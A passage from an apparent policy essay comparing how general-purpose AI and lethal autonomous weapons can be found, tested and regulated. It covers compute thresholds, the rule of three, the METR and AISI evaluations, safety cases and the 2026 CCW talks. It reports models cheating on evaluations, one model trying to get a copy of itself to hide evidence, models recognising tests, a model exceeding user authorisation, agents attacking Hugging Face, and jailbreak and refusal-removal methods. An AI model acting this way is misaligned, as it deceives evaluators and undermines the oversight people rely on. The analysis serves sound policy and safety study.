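Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, entity-based regulation, would avoid some of these problems by applying to companies instead of models. If a law covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a company above that amount couldn't escape it by training a model slightly less or distilling it into a smaller one. The law could also cover what the company does with its models before releasing them, including tests like OpenAI's. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether each updated model is a new one.

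Spending is also a flawed measure. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model, so the law would still need to define the technology. A developer could split its work between subsidiaries, although tax and competition authorities have plenty of experience with that tactic. The hardest case is a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by starting from a model released by a larger company.

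SB 53 combines the two approaches. It defines frontier models by computation but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is easy to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities. But a new company can spend several billion dollars on training before it sells anything, and those duties would not apply to it.

### Looking for autonomy in a weapon

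An inspector who opened two drones might find the same motors, cameras and explosives in both, even if one attacks only when its operator approves and the other attacks on its own. The difference may be a software setting, which an army could change after the inspector left. The expert group's capability test would help a little, because the inspector would not need to know which setting the army uses in battle. But someone would still have to examine the software to learn what the drone can do.

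Governments are unlikely to allow that. Before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require countries to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 does not provide for outside inspections. Governments would review their own weapons, exchange information about those reviews voluntarily, and investigate possible violations through their own procedures.

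Watching the weapon in action may not show whether it chose its own target either. If an army jams the radio link to a drone and the drone still hits a tank, the drone may have chosen the tank itself, or the operator may have chosen it before the link went down. According to Just Security, the drones Ukraine used to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could keep going without a signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

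Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The best-known disputed case involves the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report said forces in Libya had used it to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been acting autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. In 2025 Russia began using the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Ukraine has captured Russian drones to study, but it is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

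Some weapons are easier to classify from the outside. A gun that has to hit a missile within seconds would be of little use if a person had to approve each shot, so it probably fires without approval. But weapons like this are also the least controversial, and the drones that worry campaigners most are the hardest to classify by appearance.

### Looking for a training run

Large training runs take up a lot of space and electricity. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and manages 40% of that in practice. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take

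10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need about 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes. An electricity company would know about such a customer, and so would the chip manufacturer. There are also few suspects, and most of them announce their biggest models themselves.

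Investigators can compare these physical facts with what a developer reports. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the run give one estimate of the computation, and 6ND gives another. Meta said it used up to 16,000 chips to train its 405-billion-parameter model. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would take about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company claimed to have used a tenth of the computation on the same equipment over the same period, a regulator would have good reason to ask how the chips were used for the rest of that time.

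Biden's order also used this approach. It required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, as well as large models. A cluster that fast would need 100,000 of the chips in the example and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. By contrast, an army can change a setting on its drones without first building a comparable facility.

Training is much harder to detect at the lower thresholds. On the same assumptions, training with 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply. Reaching the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in the same time takes only 29 chips, which would fit in a few cabinets in a university basement. Detection therefore works best for the largest runs, and better training methods may let developers build dangerous models without runs that large.

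Inspectors outside a large data centre can't see what its chips are doing, either. Training a new model may look much like answering millions of customers' questions with an old one. A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies or spread the training over several sites. Inspectors would need the operators' records or access to the machines, and a government running a secret military project could refuse both. It is easier to confirm that a data centre is idle, as inspectors would have to under the training pause Bostrom described, than to confirm that a busy one is keeping to a limit.

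General-purpose AI also seems easier to find partly because the comparison is between companies under national law and foreign armies. A treaty that limited training by governments would run into some of the same secrecy as a weapons treaty, but other countries could at least look for the data centers and their power lines.

Knowing where a developer trains its models is not enough to know whether the models are safe. OpenAI is one of the easiest AI companies to find, but a regulator that relied on satellite pictures and electricity bills would have learned nothing about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

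Detection gets much harder once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download a copy. The UNIDIR primer noted in 2018 that only a few groups might be able to train the most powerful systems while many more could use them. Once trained, AlphaZero needed only four chips to play. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model took thousands of chips to train and crossed the EU's upper threshold. But Meta published the weights, along with a compressed version that runs on a single server, and no regulator can list everyone who has a copy.

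People can also change the copies. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or under four hours of computing on eight of the chips in the example. That could be enough to make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and this retraining uses about 1/150,000 of it.

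A government that wants to control open-weight models therefore has to act before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. After that, an army or an armed group could install a small model in a drone, and outsiders would again have to guess from the drone's behaviour whether a person or the model had chosen the target.

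## Can anyone test whether a general-purpose system is safe enough?

Once a regulator has found a system and decided that a rule covers it, the regulator still has to judge whether the system is safe enough. Engineers have a well-established way of doing this for narrow systems. They define the task and the conditions, run the system many times and count the failures.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

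Suppose a carmaker lets its test cars drift towards the edge of the lane 3,000 times, on the dry, flat, well-marked roads that the EU's rule describes, and the lane-keeping system responds correctly every time. The system may still fail occasionally, because one that fails on average once in 10,000 drifts would pass this test about three times out of four.

The carmaker can, however, calculate an upper limit. If p is the chance of failure on each drift, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of n correct responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

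(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

This limit applies only to drifts like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover snow. That is acceptable for the carmaker because the rule specifies where the system has to work, and next year's roads will look much like this year's.

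The developer of a chat model has no such list of conditions. A test of 3,000 exam questions gives an upper limit for the failure rate on similar questions, but most people use the model for other things. Sampling real conversations would be better, but people find new uses for each new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried out a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI concluded that a useful test should match the kinds of work the model will do and how long that work lasts. The company turned the failures into new tests, and says that improving the model's performance on them made it safer in actual use.

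Even a perfect sample of real use can miss failures that are rare but dangerous. Suppose one question in 10,000 comes from someone who wants dangerous help, and the model gives it half the time. The overall failure rate is then one in 20,000, and a random sample of 3,000 questions would contain no failures about 86% of the time. The developer could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1%, even though the model helped with half of the dangerous requests. Attackers also search for a model's weak points, whereas the drifting that a lane-keeping system corrects is not deliberate.

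People have found many ways around safety training. Bengio and colleagues report that some have succeeded by putting a harmful request in the past tense, or in a language that was rare in the training data. A developer can add each trick to its tests once someone has discovered it. Ordinary changes to a model can also cause problems that standard tests miss. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, models that researchers had retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models.

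### The same trouble with weapons

Governments that buy weapons face a version of this problem. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that are party to the protocol to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who carry out these reviews need to know what the weapon will do, and they can learn most of this about an artillery shell from tests on a firing range.

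An autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on what its sensors pick up. If a drone attacks only tanks in 3,000 desert trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate in that desert. That bound is much less reliable in a town full of buses and tractors, or against an enemy who disguises its tanks. And if the drone keeps learning after delivery, the lawyers' approval applies only to an earlier version of it.

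An army can deal with learning by freezing the software and testing again after every update. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing after changes to a system. A changing battlefield is harder to deal with because the enemy controls part of it. But commanders can limit a weapon to places that resemble the ones where it passed its tests, which is why a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea is fairly easy to review.

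Weapons are easier to test than chat models in one respect, because reviewers know what a weapon is supposed to do. A weapon that strikes a bus has failed in any trial, but whether a chat model has failed when it explains how a toxin works depends on who is asking.

### One model, three results

Some abilities of a general-purpose model seem easier to measure than its safety. METR (2026), the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, it estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

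GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted unfinished work with code inside that would reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
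|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Suppose a law required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule and covered under the other two, and even under the usual rule, 24 hours is well inside the interval around the estimate. It is hard to say which rule a legislature should choose. Counting a run as a success when the model cheated is too generous, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have succeeded without cheating. Breaking into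 the scoring system also takes skill, and a regulator might care more about that skill than the one METR set out to measure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI, the company being evaluated. This is a sensible expert judgement, but not a measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

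### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. So narrow systems can also behave differently when tested. But Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written this behaviour into the software, so investigators could look for the code and the people who wrote it.

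A chat model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

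In a later study, OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased across many tasks during training meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and newer models. If that pattern continues, test results will be hardest to trust for the most capable models, which most need testing.

Measuring emissions on the road was the answer to Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory tests, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models while they do real work. OpenAI does this with its internal models, and METR found the results for GPT-5.6 Sol oddly reassuring. The model's misconduct was fairly obvious and OpenAI caught it, which suggests that the company would also have caught something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model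 to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

A model may have a good record because it behaves well or because it is better at hiding bad behavior. If regulators reward companies for good records, they give companies a reason to train for either. METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

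### Testing what people can do with a model

Testing a model alone also can't establish how much it helps a real person. For example, a rule might require safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. Applying that rule would require an experiment with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort.

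Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The rest could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

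Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

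None of this would have set off a 20-point trigger. But if the true effect on the core tasks were at the top of that interval, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 17%. That is less than 11 points, yet the number of novices able to do the work would have more than doubled. When success is rare, a trigger in percentage points can miss a large relative increase in danger. A legislator could use a ratio instead, but ratios are hard to estimate from counts as small as four and five successes.

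Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to answer the question. They planned it expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Making it several times larger would be expensive because each participant occupied a place in a secure laboratory for two months.

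The study was also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight weeks were over, and the results came out six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against using the findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Still, the trial revealed something that cheaper tests had missed. Similar models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Anyone relying on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025. Bad tests can therefore lead to unnecessary restrictions as well as unsafe releases.

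### Where testing works

Tests are much more convincing when they check whether a model can do one specific task. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to find out whether models can carry out an entire cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

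Ten attempts don't give a precise success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with a rate of 26% to 88%, so these results alone don't prove that the newer version is better. But one completed attack proves that a model can do it. Ten failures would have proved much less, because the true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Even that limit would apply only to the same network, instructions and computing budget.

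AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes the sort of equipment that runs industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered two systems with different abilities.

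These results may also overstate what the models can do. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the tests didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI tracks progress with a larger collection of short hacking tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It is now building harder tests, including networks with active defences. If a regulator wrote the current tests into law, every leading model would soon be able to complete them, and the results would no longer distinguish between models.

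### Safety cases

Other industries have asked for a safety case when a system is too complex for a simple pass mark. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want this kind of argument from AI developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case concerns the use of a system in a given context. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

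A developer might claim that the agents in a training run cannot attack outside computers. It could support this by arguing that the machines have no connection to the internet and that staff would notice an attempted escape in time to stop it. A network inspection could provide evidence for the first point, and a series of practice escapes could provide evidence for the second. A reviewer would then look for gaps, such as a forgotten file-transfer service. The developer's claim is much easier to check than a claim that the model is safe, because it covers only one training run and one kind of danger.

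In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's guidelines for these documents cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

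By November OpenAI had started to use them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. These attempts are a good way to find holes, but they have the weakness OpenAI identified, since a more capable model may find a way out that the current ones missed.

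In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented them. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in its tests was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The decision shows that internal tests can matter. By comparing the two models, OpenAI could see that the new one had got worse without knowing how honest a model must be. This kind of comparison is useful provided that the earlier model was acceptable.

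The main weakness of these safety cases is that the company writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What a regulator could check now

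A regulator could already check most requirements about what a developer does. Inspectors can find out whether training machines have an internet connection, whether anyone monitors the agents, and whether the company reported an escape. They can check whether the company ran the tests it promised on the version it released, and whether outside testers had the access it described. They can also demand a safety case and pay experts to look for flaws in it. Passing such an inspection doesn't make a model safe, but inspectors can usually determine from logs and site visits whether the company complied.

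A limit on one measured ability is also enforceable if the rule is specific enough. A government could require extra safeguards for any model that completes a named simulated attack even once in ten attempts. The rule would have to specify the model version, the computing budget and how cheating is treated, and an institute like AISI would have to replace the test regularly. A completed attack would justify imposing the safeguards, but the law shouldn't treat ten failures as grounds for declaring the model harmless. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about experts' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, whose results vary with who makes them, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

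No regulator could currently verify that a general-purpose model has no dangerous abilities, that it behaves equally well when nobody is testing it, or that it causes serious harm less than once in a million uses. Even if the rule of three applied, verifying that rate would take three million trials without serious harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards. If a law required such a number today, companies could supply one, but the regulator could not tell whether it was right.

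## Have rules for autonomous weapons been easier to agree?

Governments can make a treaty without solving the testing problem, because they can ban a weapon outright. In 1995, they used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda for more than twelve years, but governments still haven't agreed on a treaty specifically for them.

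### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. In 1995 a Chinese state company was already offering one of these weapons for sale. That October, at a conference in Vienna, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, which came into force in 1998.

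The protocol forbids countries from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and from transferring them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight can make out from 200.

The ban on blinding lasers was acceptable largely because armies gave up so little. No major army depended on these weapons, and armies kept their rangefinders and bomb-guidance lasers. Blinding someone by accident with one of those is not a breach, although armies must take feasible precautions against it. The United States had opposed a ban, but it changed its policy shortly before the conference and then cancelled a laser designed to be mounted on a rifle. Generals also had reason to agree because a cheap blinding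 weapon would sooner or later be used on their own soldiers.

The Vienna conference also tried and failed to tighten the rules on landmines. The same governments took part under the same consensus rule, but many armies had large stocks of mines and plans that relied on them. The CCW's parties agreed on modest changes the following year. Governments that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on the CCW and wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

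Autonomous weapons are more like landmines than blinding lasers, because armies already use some of them and want more. They are also harder to define in a way that excludes other military equipment. The laser protocol defines weapons by what they are designed to do, which exempts rangefinders. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons rejected definitions based on purpose in favour of one based on capability. If the 1995 laser protocol had covered every laser capable of blinding someone, it would have included equipment that armies used every day and would probably have failed.

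### Talks about talks

Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. The CCW's parties decided in 2016 to set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and it started work in 2017.

The main division was already visible in 2018, when Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding agreement. UNODA lists the proposal among that year's working papers. Of the 88 countries at the talks, 26 opposed autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel did not support those 26, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. Russia's foreign ministry said existing international rules were enough.

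In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict continues to apply to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Almost every government could accept the principles because they created no new legal duties.

The next review conference, in December 2021, agreed only to continue talks, Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. The ICRC called the conference's decisions "missed opportunities".

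Some governments then drafted a treaty without waiting for a mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) includes a complete draft protocol from 14 states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria. The United States and several allies submitted draft articles based on existing law. In its report that year, as Digital Watch summarises it, the group said states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons attack and the length and scope of their operations, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

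In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate, to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group was to write down what an agreement might contain without saying whether there would be one or whether it would be binding. Earlier mandates had been shorter, and the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate.

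Support for a treaty grew during those three years. In a 2025 joint statement, 44 states backed a move to negotiations (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

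The majorities were larger in New York, where the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by vote, so no single country can stop it. However, its resolutions on weapons don't bind anyone. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons received 166 votes in favour, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on such resolutions before the full Assembly does, 156 states supported one in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, and 163 backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. These votes are good evidence of what most governments want, but they don't show that the governments building the weapons want the same thing.

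The CCW was struggling to hold its ordinary meetings by then. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and included no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In a paper for that meeting, Australia (2025) and 49 other countries complained about attempts to keep observers out.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group finished its list of elements on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A few days later its chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the list to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and require "control and human judgment" to ensure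 that its use complies with that law. They also include measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk, the latter based on a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what its effects will be.

The agreement on human control was a real advance. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States all opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia thought it was subjective, and the United States objected that it was new and not a requirement of existing law. A year later the American representative praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". The final version describes control as a way to comply with existing law, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept. Many of its supporters had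 wanted control to be a legal requirement in its own right.

The group reached consensus partly by cutting text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, in den Bosch explains why he dropped one paragraph. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have suggested that existing obligations were optional. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing among other issues. Its representative later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the group at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

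Türkiye had reservations even about the remaining text. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in several paragraphs refers only to obligations each state already has. It also put on record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding agreement, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day.

The elements do keep the outline of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's version, as reported in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), would prohibit weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people. It would therefore ban a drone programmed to attack anyone carrying a rifle. It would allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but could limit where and for how long the crew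 leaves the gun in automatic mode.

This proposal is far more precise than the demand to keep a human in the loop, which Bostrom criticised in 2018. But the expert group did not agree to its most important prohibition, a ban on targeting people. In August the ICRC (2026) was still asking for that ban to be added to any future treaty. France thought the report was a good basis for further work but listed other gaps, including how lawyers should review a modified weapon and how far a weapon may change the limits of its own mission.

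### The review conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most governments had set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria said another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything, and South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement, though it was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. Panama doubted the expert group was worth keeping if it would only repeat the discussions of the past ten years, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days at most.

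Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions. Its representative said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, that each state should decide how to control its own weapons, and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. The United States wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more meetings each year and subgroups on technical questions. China took no clear side and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

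Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished in a year, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that the September elements provided a clear basis for this. The United States had suggested in October that negotiations should take five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

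Procedural disputes took up much of the week. Russia first contested the presence of outside observers and then demanded changes to the final document, Exame reports. Its objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On the last scheduled day, a diplomat told reporters that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. The diplomat did not name it, but Exame identified Russia as the main obstacle.

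The talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference then gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

Press accounts of the night differ in ways that affect who gets the blame:

- Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, mentions only Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots*, citing Euronews, adds Israel, which would fit Israel's earlier positions.
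- Yeni Şafak gives "develop" as the word that replaced "negotiate". The Associated Press has "elaborate", and so does Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, in remarks quoted by A News. RTS broadcasts in French, so the difference may only be one of translation.
- Estimates of support for a binding treaty range from "nearly 100" states to "over 100". The lower figures don't contradict the 163 votes in New York, where many countries outside the CCW can vote.

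Among the opponents, Russia resisted any negotiations, while the United States seems to have been willing to negotiate slowly as long as nobody promised a binding result. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays The Guardian, draws a similar distinction between Russian obstruction and American reluctance. It adds that Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, was among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol.

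Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one and said "an opportunity has been missed", much as it had in 2021. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

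The conference made some progress. The new mandate requires the experts to write an agreement, rather than list what one might contain as they did under the old mandate. But they still decide by consensus, so a government that dislikes the draft in 2028 can block it, or accept it on condition that it never becomes binding.

### Did governments know what to ask for?

There may be no treaty on autonomous weapons because nobody knew what it should say. If so, autonomous weapons have had the same problem as superintelligence in 2018, when Bostrom could not name a clear, concrete thing for governments to do. The alternative is that most governments knew what they wanted, but a few powerful ones opposed it.

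There is decent evidence that ignorance made agreement harder, especially in the early years. In 2018 governments disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was, and the best-known demand, for a human in the loop, could easily be met by giving someone a meaningless button to press. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition and human control as key areas of disagreement in October 2025. At the talks that September, according to Reaching Critical Will, delegates were debating what "lethal" should mean when the same weapon can destroy a building or kill the people inside.

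Ignorance does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In September 2026, the expert group agreed on a description of the weapons and a general requirement of human control, which should have removed much of the uncertainty about what to regulate. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots had specific lists of what to prohibit, and 14 states had already drafted a whole protocol. Yet eleven weeks after the agreement, Russia and the United States still opposed binding rules. Russia's objection was that new prohibitions were unnecessary and the weapons were useful, not that the proposals were too vague.

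The September agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the group reached it by leaving out some of the hardest questions. An American diplomat could fairly say that governments had not yet agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and that a treaty should answer this. But such questions are normally settled during negotiations, and the drafters of the laser protocol did not need to agree on every detail before they started. A government that doesn't want a treaty can also prolong the uncertainty by rejecting each definition that others propose.

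Much of the delay up to about 2023 therefore happened because governments didn't know what rules to ask for, while most of the delay since then has come from unwillingness to agree. This matters for the comparison with general-purpose AI because research can help governments work out what to ask for, but does much less to resolve their disagreements.

### Is existing law enough?

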